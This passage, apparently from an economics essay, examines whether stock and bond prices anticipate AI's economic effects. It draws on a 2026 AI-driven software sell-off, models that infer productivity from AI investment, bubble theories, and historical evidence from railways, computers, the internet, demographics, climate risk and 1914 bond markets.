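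### Does AI cut a company's costs or replace its product?

Soon after the sell-off began, the Kent Clark Center asked its panel of finance professors whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services within five years would "substantially reduce" the current valuations of companies with a large percentage of white-collar employees. Of the 41 panel members, 36 answered. Weighted by confidence, the answers were 61% "uncertain", 21% "disagree", 8% "strongly disagree" and 10% "agree".

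Darrell Duffie of Stanford said that AI's effect on a company depends on whether the company buys or sells white-collar services. An insurer that employs lawyers saves money if AI does legal work cheaply, but a company that sells legal services may lose customers. This helps explain why investors reacted so differently in 2022 and 2026. Eisfeldt and colleagues measured how AI affects the work a company pays for, while the 2026 sell-off concerned the products software companies sell. IBM pays for a lot of office work and also sells technology services, so AI could help or hurt it.

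Even a company that saves on wages may not keep the savings. Dimitris Papanikolaou of Northwestern pointed out that newer companies built around AI could move faster and displace established ones. Haoxiang Zhu of MIT expected surviving companies to lose the power to set their prices. John Campbell of Harvard thought a company's shares would lose value only if AI destroyed the advantages that protect the company from competitors. Otherwise, he thought, the company could employ fewer people and be worth just as much.

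Anil Kashyap of Chicago Booth rejected Citrini's scenario because it required large organisations to change far faster than is plausible. That is a good argument against a collapse within five years, but a weaker one against a gradual decline over twenty, which would also lower share prices today.

Robert Stambaugh of Wharton replied that if the market is efficient, nobody should expect a substantial fall for any reason. This is right on average, but the panel had to assume that the boom happens. The company with a one-in-five chance of ruin after its tenth payment is correctly priced at about $17.50, but its shares would fall to about $7.50 if ruin became certain.

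The poll doesn't contradict the fall in software shares. It covered every company with many office workers, including banks and insurers that mostly buy software, and most of the panel's answers expressed uncertainty.

### The fall of 5 November

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 ballot measures about data centres and supported some kind of restriction in all but one case. Texas, where companies plan to build 27% of new US data centre capacity, elected a governor who had promised an immediate halt to new approvals. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5% and the S&P 500 by 4.4%, their largest one-day falls since April 2025. Nvidia lost about 9% and the memory chip maker Micron 17%. The next day the Nasdaq rose by 1.09%, recovering less than a fifth of the loss (Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout;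 Trump doubles down on data centers*).

The timing is hard to reconcile with an efficient market. Investors already knew on Wednesday that voters had backed restrictions, yet shares rose that day. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said on Wednesday that building in the United States would be harder and that every hyperscaler was considering other countries. It also reports that the analyst Dan Ives told clients on Thursday that he now expected growth in technology companies' investment to peak in 2027, instead of 2028 or 2029. Both were interpreting election results that were already public.

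CoreWeave's investors had reacted faster. Its shares were down 9% around midday on Thursday and 18% over two days, so they must have fallen about 10% on Wednesday, while the wider market was rising. CoreWeave depends on new data centres more directly than almost any other listed company, and its investors seem to have understood the result at once, a day before investors in larger companies.

The size of the fall is easier to defend. Ives estimated that at least 10% of planned US data centres for AI would never be built and that others would be delayed. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that data centres provided $75.2 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion revenue in one recent quarter. Losing 10% of data centre sales would therefore cut Nvidia's revenue by about 9%, close to the percentage fall in its share price. The loss may be smaller, because companies can build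 abroad. Ives considered the sell-off an overreaction and told clients to buy.

The November fall also provides a rough test of whether the fear of AI disruption that drove down software shares in February had persisted. If AI threatens software companies, slower construction of data centres should help them, at least compared with other companies. But software shares also fell on 5 November. This is only weak evidence that the fear had faded, because investors in a panic often sell everything, and all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell that day.

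### What AI investment implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from companies' AI spending rather than their share prices. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. Their forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They ask how much more productive the equipment must have become for this spending to break even.

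They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies owned $620 billion of it. In the model, the best amount of equipment to own is proportional to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor x, the companies therefore want $620 billion times x. Between 2024 and 2027 they must replace one year's wear on the old equipment, buy the additional equipment, and replace three years' wear on the larger total. Spending over the four years comes to $2,452 billion, so

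2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x],

which gives x = 2.69. Managers are investing as though productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7 times.

The AI sector produced only about 3% of US output before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 makes the whole economy only about 5% larger. Wachter and Wachter then allow for a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

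| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

Only the first row follows from current spending. The two economists chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they justify the range with industry forecasts. Even in the last row, the extra growth is less than 7% a year, far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues call explosive.

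Investors can therefore value AI companies very highly while having low expectations for the economy. They may expect a small sector to nearly triple in size but national income to be only 5% higher. The increase could be even smaller, because the model holds output outside the AI sector constant, while real AI companies may take revenue from older software firms.

The paper does use share prices for the years after 2030. The S&P 500's dividends are about 1% of its price, and Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a real return of about 8%, so dividends must grow by 7% a year to make up the difference. They conclude that investors see about a 4% chance each year of another jump. This figure depends heavily on the required return. If investors required only 6%, the same prices would imply growth of 5%. Large US companies also return more money through share buybacks than through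 dividends, and counting the buybacks would lower the growth estimate further.

Interest rates rise only a little in the model, even when AI eventually dominates the economy. With risk aversion of 3, the risk-free rate rises by about half a percentage point and the extra return investors require on shares by about three percentage points. Investors require this higher return because shares pay most after a productivity jump, when an extra dollar is worth least to them. Faster growth would also make government debt safer, which could lower Treasury yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points and offset much of the increase. AI share prices can therefore reflect optimism even if bond yields have hardly moved in response to AI.

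All of this assumes that the managers are right, or at least not destroying value on average. Wachter and Wachter consider whether each company is overspending because it hopes to win the whole market. When they repeated the calculation for each company separately, the implied rise in productivity ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. A race could explain some of the spending, but even a company that expected to be the only survivor would need a large rise in productivity to justify its spending. If all the managers are too optimistic about the technology, the calculation overstates the rise in productivity.

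### Could AI shares be in a bubble?

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future payments cannot justify. Wang and Chen point out that testing for one runs into the joint hypothesis problem. They think bubbles are most likely among private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centre projects, and less likely among large chipmakers that already earn a lot. Their paper reviews other research, including a 2019 study which found that an industry whose shares have risen very steeply is more likely to crash, but does not necessarily have lower average returns afterwards. An investor who suspects a bubble therefore can't count on making money by selling.

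Caballero gives a more precise version of the bubble view, in which AI shares are overpriced but AI still transforms the economy. His model has two possible long-run outcomes, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. If investors value shares rationally from the start, nobody finds it worthwhile to build enough AI capital, and the economy stays at the low level. Temporary overoptimism raises share prices, which helps companies fund more building. Once they have built enough, rational investors are willing to maintain the capital, and the economy reaches the high level, where wages are also higher.

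In this model, if investors correct their overoptimism before the capital reaches the threshold, construction stops and the economy falls back towards its earlier state. If they do so later, share prices fall but the data centres remain, so a crash in AI shares would be poor evidence that AI had failed, just as the dot-com crash was poor evidence that the internet had failed.

Caballero shows that this could happen but does not establish that AI shares are overpriced now. AI equipment also wears out quickly. At the 25% a year that Wachter and Wachter assume, nearly 60% of today's equipment would be gone within three years. Investors would have to remain willing to pay for replacements after the optimism ended, and that condition is much harder to meet for AI chips than it was for railway tracks or fibre-optic cables.

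## Did share prices foresee earlier technological revolutions?

Economists can compare the share prices of railway, computer and internet companies with the profits and losses that followed, which nobody can yet do for AI. An investor can be right that a technology will matter but wrong about when, or about which companies will profit.

### Did investors see computers coming in 1973?

The US stock market was worth 113% of GDP in 1968 but only 45% in 1974, and it stayed at about that level for ten years. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that the market fell because information technology threatened to make the equipment and methods of existing companies obsolete. In their account, the companies that would profit from the technology were still private or did not exist yet, so the market as a whole lost value even though the news was good for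 the economy.

The dates fit reasonably well. Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, and affordable personal computers appeared within two years, but Microsoft did not go public until 1986. By 1996 the stock market was worth 132% of GDP. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise in the market's value between 1981 and 1996.

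*The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) models this process. In the model, new capital destroys old capital after a delay, but share prices fall at once, just as the $20 company's price fell to $17.50 on news of a danger ten years away. The working-paper version (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2000) lists three assumptions the argument needs: investors anticipated the IT revolution by early 1973, established companies resisted it, and the threat of a takeover was too weak to make them change before the mid-1980s.

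The best evidence for this account is that shares fell most in the industries that used IT most heavily. Households also behaved as if they expected higher incomes, saving less and spending more even though they had lost so much wealth in shares. Between 1974 and 1982, shares in small companies did almost four times as well as the S&P 500, which Jovanovic attributes to large companies' resistance to the new technology. This evidence is weaker, because small companies can do well for many other reasons.

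### The oil crisis as a rival explanation

Share prices fell most in the last quarter of 1973 and during 1974, immediately after the October oil embargo. Jovanovic doubts that oil was the cause, because energy was a small part of most companies' costs and shares in oil-intensive industries fell no more than others. He also argues that an oil shock should reduce current earnings more than future ones, so the market's value should have risen relative to national income.

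A model by the economist Chao Wei supports Jovanovic's doubts. When real energy prices rise by 80% in the model, the stock market loses only 2.2% of its value, because wages fall and offset most of the extra cost.

Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, reply that expensive energy raised fuel bills and also made existing machines obsolete, because companies switched to new ones that used less energy. They measure the effect with Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its physical assets. For US companies as a whole, q fell from an average of 1.06 between 1962 and 1972 to 0.55 between 1974 and 1984. In their model, the energy shock lowers market value by 24%, nearly half of the actual fall. In the published version (2010), they attribute about a third of the fall to this mechanism,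 or more than half if they include government investment subsidies.

They confirm that energy-intensive industries did not suffer the largest falls. If obsolete machines caused the falls, however, shares should have fallen most in industries that later cut their energy use most. The correlation between the fall in share prices and the later cut in energy use is 0.28, which has the right sign but is weak.

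*Can technological change explain the stock market collapse of 1974?* (Peralta-Alva, 2002) found a serious problem with the computer explanation too, using a model in which companies choose how much to invest. In the model, news that a better technology would arrive later did not lower Tobin's q. The technology's arrival could halve q, but only if total investment doubled and GDP and consumption grew strongly. But US growth slowed from the mid-1960s until 1979. Peralta-Alva also cites a model by Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau in which the IT revolution lowers q by only 7%.

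Investors in 1974 may simply have expected slower growth. Productivity growth fell by about two thirds around that time, which could explain a large fall in share prices, although Peralta-Alva could not use it to explain why they stayed low for so long. The 1970s are weak evidence that investors foresaw the computer age, because the fall in prices has at least three plausible causes and no model fits all the data. Even if Greenwood and Jovanovic are right, investors identified the losers more than ten years before they could buy shares in most of the winners.

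### How prices could rise and then fall without a mistake

Shares in companies that use a new technology often rise steeply and then crash. Many economists see this as a sign of irrational excitement, but Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which fully rational investors produce the same pattern.

In the model, nobody knows at first how productive the technology will be, so a few small companies try it while everyone else watches. The uncertainty makes these companies' shares more valuable. Suppose a company will pay $1 next year, and its payments are equally likely to grow by 1% or 5% a year after that. At a discount rate of 8%, it is worth $14.29 in the bad case and $33.33 in the good case, or $23.81 on average. A company certain to grow at 3% is worth $20.

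Investors demand no extra return for this uncertainty while the technology is small. If it fails, shareholders in the companies developing it lose money, but almost everyone else's wealth is unchanged, and investors can spread their money across many such companies. Economists call this idiosyncratic risk.

If the early results are good, expected profits rise, and so do share prices. But good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once it does, everyone's wealth depends on how well the technology works. The risk is then systematic, meaning that investors can no longer avoid it by diversifying, so they will hold the shares only at a lower price.

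The following invented numbers show how this can outweigh good news. A new company is equally likely to disappoint or succeed. M is the stochastic discount factor, the value today of a dollar in each case.

| Stage | Payment and M if it disappoints | Payment and M if it succeeds | Expected payment | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | $50, M = 0.5 | $150, M = 0.5 | $100 | $50 |
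| Good early results | $100, M = 0.5 | $200, M = 0.5 | $150 | $75 |
| Whole economy about to adopt | $110, M = 0.8 | $210, M = 0.2 | $160 | $65 |

The share price falls at the end even though the expected payment rises at every stage. This is because the company now pays most when everyone is rich and an extra dollar matters little, and least when everyone has switched to a disappointing technology.

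In the full model, if the whole economy adopts the technology immediately, a share is worth e^(−γA²s²) times its value if adoption were impossible. γ is risk aversion, s is the remaining uncertainty about the yearly productivity gain, and A is roughly the number of years over which the gain will build up. With Pástor and Veronesi's standard settings, after eight years of learning and with 22 years left, γ is 4, s is about 3.5 percentage points and A is 19.2. The share is then worth about 83% less with immediate adoption than if adoption were impossible.

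Investors in the model never expect a crash. Pástor and Veronesi simulated the economy 50,000 times, and on average investors earned exactly the return they had expected. Prices rose and then fell only in the simulations where the economy eventually adopted the technology, and investors could not know in advance whether it would.

### What railways and the internet add

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American railways before the Civil War. In the 1840s it was unclear whether railways would replace canals, which were much cheaper for freight. Track then grew from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860, and the first railway bridge across the Mississippi opened in 1856. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares fell by 58% and other shares by 34%.

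The model also predicts that the new technology's shares will move more closely with the rest of the market as adoption approaches. Economists measure this with beta, the percentage by which a share typically moves when the market moves by 1%. The beta of railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856, then fell to about 1.0 after 1857.

This evidence is suggestive, but a banking panic hit the United States in 1857 and would have lowered share prices anyway. Each estimate of beta uses only 36 monthly observations. The railway price index trended downwards over the whole period, partly because it leaves out dividends, so the data support the predicted fall better than the rise before it.

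The data on the internet boom are better. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell about 75% to its 1996 level by October 2002. Shares on the older exchanges rose and fell much less. The Nasdaq's beta rose from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002, as the model predicts. US productivity growth then rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005.

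However, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) found a flaw in the theory in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. The crash appears in a simplified version of the model, where the economy can adopt the new technology only on one fixed date. Shortly before that date, a little good news can change the outlook from no adoption ever to imminent adoption, so the risk jumps. In the more realistic version, the economy can adopt the technology at any time, so each piece of good news brings adoption only slightly closer. The risk then increases gradually, and share prices keep rising.

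Pástor and Veronesi reported that the two versions behave similarly, but for the realistic version they showed only the ratio of market value to book value (the capital that companies have accumulated). This ratio can fall while share prices rise, if capital grows faster. Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of the main settings in the realistic version, and none produced a crash. They could produce a crash only with settings they consider implausible.

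They also found that in the internet crash, the profitability of technology companies fell sharply along with their share prices. If Pástor and Veronesi's mechanism had caused the crash, share prices should have fallen while profits were still improving. The simplest explanation for the crash is therefore bad news about profits.

### Were investors wrong?

Bad news alone does not prove that the earlier prices were irrational. If investors learn that the company worth $23.81 will grow at 1% instead of 5%, its price falls by 40%, even though it was correctly priced before. A better test is whether investors made mistakes they could have avoided at the time.

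British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, during the railway mania, and by 1850 they had lost about two thirds of their peak value. They fell even though the technology worked. Companies built thousands of miles of line, much of it still in use, and traffic kept growing. But the new lines often competed with existing ones and cost more than their promoters had promised, so dividends fell. Investors could see at the time how many rival lines other companies were proposing, so the overpricing looks more like an avoidable error than bad luck.

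Telecommunications companies made a similar mistake in the 1990s. They laid billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre, some of which was still unused when Pástor and Veronesi wrote in 2009. The two economists call this significant overinvestment and accept that irrationality may have contributed to it. Their model can't address the question, because its investors put only a negligible amount of money into the new technology.

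In both booms, investors were right that the technology would spread but too optimistic about what its owners would earn. Competition explains much of the shortfall, because when many companies build the same thing, customers get most of the benefit through lower prices. The internet became as important as its enthusiasts had hoped, but the Nasdaq did not regain its March 2000 peak until 2015.

### Profits that nobody can buy yet

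Even a correctly priced stock market may leave out much of what a new technology will earn, because investors cannot yet buy shares in many of the companies that will profit from it. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) models an economy where new generations arrive with new ideas. Innovation raises total output but takes profits from existing companies and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Today's investors would like to insure themselves by buying a share of future innovators' profits, but they cannot, because those innovators have not yet founded their companies and may not have been born.

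*Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) compares all the dividends that US companies pay with the dividends on one share of the S&P 500. Dividends per share grow about two percentage points a year more slowly than total dividends. An investor who wants to own the whole market has to keep selling some existing shares to buy those of newly listed companies. If total dividends grow by 3% a year and dividends per share by 1%, after thirty years the total will have risen by 143%, but the investor's own dividends by only 35%.

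In their model, this changes the value of money in a boom. Suppose a new technology raises total profits by 10%, but new companies take a fifth of them. Existing shareholders are left with 1.10 × 0.8 = 0.88 of their earlier profits, a 12% drop. Nearly everyone in the model is in this position, because only a tiny group founds the successful companies. With risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is then worth 29% more to the typical investor (1/0.88²). If everyone shared the gains equally, it would be worth 17% less (1/1.10²).

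Investors who expect such a boom would save more, which could lower interest rates. Caleb Maresca's model of AGI describes a similar effect, but the worried savers here own shares.

Displacement risk also affects which shares investors prefer. Growth companies have shares that are expensive relative to their current assets, while value companies have shares that are cheap. According to Kogan, innovation displaces the average growth company less than the average value company. Growth shares therefore offer some protection against displacement, so investors accept lower average returns on them. A high price for a technology company may partly reflect demand for this protection, as well as optimism about its profits.

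The 2015 paper attributes about a third of the extra return on US shares between 1966 and 2012 to displacement risk. That estimate is imprecise, and the model needs high risk aversion (a γ of 10) to produce an extra return of even 2% a year from displacement alone. But the basic point holds whatever the exact numbers, because owning every listed US company in 1973 gave an investor no share of Microsoft, which was founded two years later.

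Investors can reduce the problem by buying into companies before they list. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2024) extends the theory to private equity and similar funds. These funds can buy into young companies but not ones that don't exist yet, and most of the profit may go to a handful of founders.

### Timing, direction and winners

Investors have found timing hardest to predict. Electric power appeared around 1880 but did not noticeably raise US productivity until the 1920s. The Nasdaq peaked more than two years before the rise in productivity that Pástor and Veronesi link to the internet. If Greenwood and Jovanovic are right about the 1970s, shares fell more than a decade before the new companies took over. Experts do no better: in 2000, Jovanovic suggested that if history repeated itself, the next major technology would arrive in 2040.

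The record on whether a technology will change the economy looks better, since investors paid high prices for railway and internet shares and both technologies changed it. But share prices have also soared without such a change. Biotechnology shares reached record valuations in the 1980s, and most then lost three quarters of their value within a few years. Electronics shares boomed and fell in the early 1960s, long before computers reached most offices. A boom in AI shares is therefore modest evidence that AI will transform the economy. None of these cases shows whether investors would price a risk of extinction, because none of the technologies posed one.

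Investors who bought a whole generation of new companies have sometimes done well even if they could not pick the winners. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2000) found that US companies listed between 1918 and 1934 were not overvalued, despite the crash of 1929 and the Great Depression. Companies that went public in the 1920s were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998, far more than companies that went public in any earlier decade. Most of the overvalued shares in the 1920s belonged to older companies.

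Jovanovic predicted in June 2000 that the surviving internet companies would likewise make up for the failures "to an extraordinary extent". Amazon, at least, fits the prediction. Its shares fell by more than 90% after the boom, but the company was later worth over $1 trillion. Even so, anyone who bought the whole Nasdaq at its peak waited 15 years to break even.

The way historians choose their cases biases all of these judgements. Railways and the internet are famous because they succeeded, while few people study the share prices of companies behind failed technologies, such as airships. In Pástor and Veronesi's simulations, looking only at successful technologies makes unpredictable crashes look predictable. Studying only successes can also make correct prices look too low. Suppose ten technologies each have a one-in-ten chance of success, and a company in each will be worth $100 if its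 technology succeeds and nothing if it fails. Ignoring discounting and any reward for risk, each company should cost $10. If one succeeds, a historian who studies only that company will conclude that investors missed a tenfold gain. To judge whether $10 was the right price, the historian would also have to count the nine failures.

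## Do investors overlook slow changes they could have forecast?

Population change offers the best test of whether investors look far enough ahead, because they could have forecast it. Nearly all the children who will start school in five years are already alive, and anyone can look up how many there are. Past technologies are a poor test because nobody in 1975 could have predicted when the internet boom would happen.

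In *Demographics and Industry Returns* (2007), DellaVigna and Pollet tested whether share prices in 48 US industries reflected predictable changes in demand. They found that prices responded to a change when it was about four to eight years away, which could be long after investors had the information to forecast it.

### From births to share prices

The two economists illustrate the idea with school buses. If unusually many babies are born in 2004, demand for school buses will rise in 2010. Bus makers will then earn more if new competitors cannot easily enter the business. In an efficient market, their shares should rise in 2004. If investors look only five years ahead, the shares will rise in 2005 instead, and anyone who had read the birth figures could have predicted the rise.

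Suppose the bus maker is the $20 company from the earlier example, whose payments grow by 3% a year, and the baby boom will raise every payment from the seventh year onwards by 10%. The extra payments are worth $1.50 today, so the price should rise to $21.50 at once. If other investors notice the increase only when the first larger payment is five years away, and then expect it to last, someone who bought early will gain about 8% on top of the normal return.

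DellaVigna and Pollet forecast demand using only data that investors had at the time. To forecast 1975 toy sales using data available in 1965, for example, they started with the population of each age and used birth and death rates to estimate how many people of each age would be alive in 1975. They then multiplied each estimate by the amount people of that age spent on toys in the latest household survey, from 1960–61, and added up the results.

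The population forecasts were good, explaining 84% of the variation in how fast different age groups grew over the next five years and 70% over the five years after that. For people aged 18 and under, the second figure was only 42%, because many of the children had not been born when the forecast began. Calling industries such as toys "predictable" at the longer horizon therefore slightly overstates how well their demand could be forecast.

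Demand for textbooks is one example of a change that investors could have forecast. In 1975, the small generation born after the baby boom was moving through school, while the last baby boomers were reaching college. The method forecast that over the next five years, demand for school books would shrink by 0.9% a year and demand for college textbooks would grow by 2.7% a year. Both trends would later reverse, as births recovered and the smaller generation reached college. An investor who looked five years ahead would have preferred college publishers, but one who looked ten years ahead would have known that their advantage was temporary, because everyone who would be 20 in 1985 was already ten years old.

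In the 20 industries where demand depends most on consumers' ages, an extra percentage point of annual demand growth raised the return on shareholders' capital from an average of 11.1% to 13.8%.

Between 1974 and 2003, an extra percentage point of annual demand growth five to ten years ahead predicted that an industry's shares would return 8.9 percentage points more over the next year, after adjusting for market movements. Growth over the next five years had no clear effect. In separate tests of each future year, growth four to eight years ahead predicted returns, and the effect was largest at seven. This pattern is consistent with share prices already reflecting nearer changes and investors not yet having begun to think about more distant ones.

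DellaVigna and Pollet also simulated a portfolio that bought industries forecast to grow strongly in the distant future and sold short those forecast to grow weakly. It earned over 6% a year more than its exposure to the market would explain.

Professional analysts also rarely forecast earnings as far as five years ahead. Of 4,144 companies in a 1990 database, 96% had at least one earnings forecast for two years ahead, 47% had one for three years, and fewer than 10% had one for five.

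### Not noticing, or not being able to wait

Investors may fail to act on a coming change because they don't notice it, or because they have short horizons and can't wait for the profit. Either can cause the same pricing error, but better information would help only the investors who hadn't noticed the change.

DellaVigna and Pollet favour inattention as the explanation because their portfolio earned large returns even over a single year, which should have attracted managers whose clients judge them annually. But the paper's standard error implies that these returns varied by about 15 percentage points from year to year, so the portfolio would have disappointed clients in roughly one year in three. Some managers may therefore have understood the demographics and still not wanted the trade.

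Demand growth over the next few years did not predict returns, so investors evidently noticed demographic change once it was close enough. If they had ignored population figures because the figures barely change from day to day, and had reacted only when companies announced higher earnings, that growth should have predicted returns.

### Droughts and rising seas

Climate change is also slow, and economists have found evidence both that investors neglect it and that they price it.

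Hong, Li and Xu (2019), in *Climate risks and market efficiency*, studied food companies in 31 countries. They measured each country's long-run drought trend with an index of temperature and soil moisture that begins in the early 1900s. Peru and Israel were drying fastest, while New Zealand was becoming wetter. Each year, the researchers ranked the countries using only earlier readings and compared the worst fifth with the best fifth.

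Over the next three years, food companies' profits in the drying countries fell by about 1.1% of total assets relative to profits in countries with improving trends. Since these companies typically earned about 5% on their assets, profits were more than a fifth lower. Between 1985 and 2014, food shares returned 0.33% a month above the risk-free rate in the drying countries and 0.89% in the others, a difference of about 7% a year. Over three years, the gap in returns was about as large as the gap in profits, which is what we would expect if share prices had not initially reflected the drought trend at all.

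The three economists repeated the test on other industries and found no significant effect, which makes it less likely that the drying countries simply had weak stock markets. Fixing the rankings in 1984 also gave results similar to their original ones. But each fifth contains only about six countries. Most of the companies are also small, so trading on the trend would have been expensive. Outside the United States, the drought figures come from a global dataset that climate scientists described in 2004, so an investor in 1985 might have had to calculate the trend from old weather records. That is much harder than looking up the number of births.

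Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Sea Level Rise Exposure and Municipal Bond Yields*, found that bond investors demand compensation for a distant climate risk. They studied bonds issued by coastal US school districts, which rely heavily on local property taxes to repay their debts. They compared districts in the same county at the same time to separate the effect of sea level risk from that of other local conditions. They had suitable data on 31,352 bonds from 373 districts, but analysed California's separately because its school funding depends less on local property values.

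By 2015, bonds yielded 5.3 basis points more in districts where the share of homes exposed to six feet of sea-level rise was ten percentage points higher. That difference is 9% of the average extra yield on these bonds over the safest municipal debt. An extra 5.3 basis points would lower the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years by about 1%. The effect was larger for long-maturity bonds, as it should be if investors consider the distant future.

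Investors did not clearly charge for the risk until 2013. Between 2007 and 2010, scientists' worst-case projections of sea-level rise by 2100 had risen from about three feet to five, and their projections had become more uncertain. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think this uncertainty drove most of the effect, because the effect remained when they controlled for house prices.

A 5.3-basis-point premium shows that investors noticed the risk, but it may still be too small or too large. *Sea Level Rise and Municipal Bond Yields* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, called the effects "economically small" and concluded that investors did not see a high probability of default from rising seas in the near future. The economist Marcus Painter had found a much larger effect, beginning in 2007. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues re-examined his data, the effect peaked in 2009 and then faded,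 so he may have been measuring the effect of the financial crisis.

Better information may explain why investors priced rising seas but apparently not droughts. A US government website shows which land would flood at each sea level, so a lender can check a particular school district. Another possible reason is that the drought study begins in 1985, when investors may have been less aware of climate change. But Hong and colleagues found almost the same effect in 1985–1999 as in later years, so awareness of droughts does not seem to have improved much.

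### Bond prices before the First World War

Investors can also miss a sudden disaster. In *Earning from History?* (2008), the historian Niall Ferguson examines government bond yields in the weeks before the First World War. A Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria on 28 June 1914, and Austria declared war on Serbia a month later. Lenders who expected a great war should have demanded higher yields.

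| Government bond | 26 June | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.29% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.62% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.92% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 4.94% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

Until the final week before the First World War, only Austrian government bond yields had risen much. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914 for five months. By the end of the year, British government bonds had lost 9.3% of their value and Austrian ones 23%. Anyone who held British government bonds until 1920 lost 46% after inflation.

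Investors had long known that a great war would be ruinous. *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson, 2005) reports that most commentators expected bond prices to fall steeply, and that in 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch predicted an immediate fall of 25–50% in the price of securities. If investors accepted even the lower figure, a rise of five percentage points in the chance of war should have cut bond prices by about 1.25%, raising the British yield from 3.33% to 3.37%. Instead, the yield fell to 3.29% by 17 July. Unless something else was pushing British yields down, investors seem to have raised their estimate of the chance of war very little, if at all. The Russian yield is less informative because eight weekly readings in a row were identical, which suggests that few people were trading the bond.

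Investors may have judged war unlikely, and with good reason. The great powers had recently come through crises over Morocco and the Balkans without fighting each other. Ferguson argues that historians, who know that war broke out, make it look far more probable than it was.

The other interpretation is that investors missed a visible danger. Ferguson thinks they knew a great war was possible but could not put a probability on it. He quotes John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that people in this position assume the present is a good guide to the future. *Political risk and the international bond market* (2006) adds that political events had affected London bond prices much less since 1881 than in earlier decades. Ferguson attributes this mainly to the growing separation of national bond markets, but he says that separation cannot explain why London was so slow to react in 1914.

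A single war can't settle the question, because an event with a 5% chance sometimes happens. Investors were much more alert before the Second World War. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in 1933, and French bonds followed in 1935. Ferguson suggests that investors learn mainly from recent history and that a world war stops affecting their behaviour after about 25 years. Economists call this kind of forgetting disaster myopia. The economist Hélène Rey, commenting on his paper, objected that he was generalising from only four cases, and that investors behaved differently in each.

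### Could the evidence for neglect be wrong?

The extra returns in the demographic and drought studies may be a fair reward for risk that the economists failed to measure. DellaVigna and Pollet accept that they can't rule this out. But to explain their result, the risk would have to be linked to demand five to ten years ahead and not to demand over the next five years, and it is hard to think of such a risk.

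Risk is even less likely to explain the drought result. Investors normally demand higher returns on shares that a danger could harm, just as coastal school districts pay higher yields. But food shares in the drying countries earned lower returns, which would make sense if they were overpriced to begin with.

A more serious problem is that these results could be due to chance. If neither effect were real, a result as strong as DellaVigna and Pollet's main estimate would occur about 3% of the time, and one as strong as Hong and colleagues' about 4% of the time. Those probabilities are low for a single test, but finance researchers test many ideas. Someone who tests 20 unrelated ideas, all of them false, has a 64% chance of finding at least one result that is significant at the 5% level.

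Some of the results also depend on the choice of sample or method. When DellaVigna and Pollet included all 48 industries, their portfolio's extra return fell to 2.7% a year, which could easily be luck. Starting in 1939 instead of 1974 gave 4%, also statistically insignificant. An early draft of the drought study by Hong and colleagues used a country's recent droughts instead of its long-run trend and reported a return of 9.2% a year, which differed in size from the later version's result but had the same direction.

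Trading strategies also tend to earn less after researchers publish them. This can happen because the original result was luck and disappears in new data, or because it was real and traders copy the strategy until it stops paying. The second explanation would mean that investors had overlooked something and then learned. DellaVigna and Pollet's return data end in 2003, four years before publication. Their data are public, so others can check the calculations, but testing whether the pattern lasted requires later returns. The drought study provides some independent support because it finds a similar delay in other countries and for a different kind of slow change, though it does not repeat the demographic test.

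Given these studies, it is fairly likely that investors sometimes neglect predictable changes more than about five years away, at least in small industries that few analysts follow. The evidence is weaker for large markets such as US Treasury bonds, where far more money is available to correct pricing errors.

### Why neglect of AGI is harder to prove

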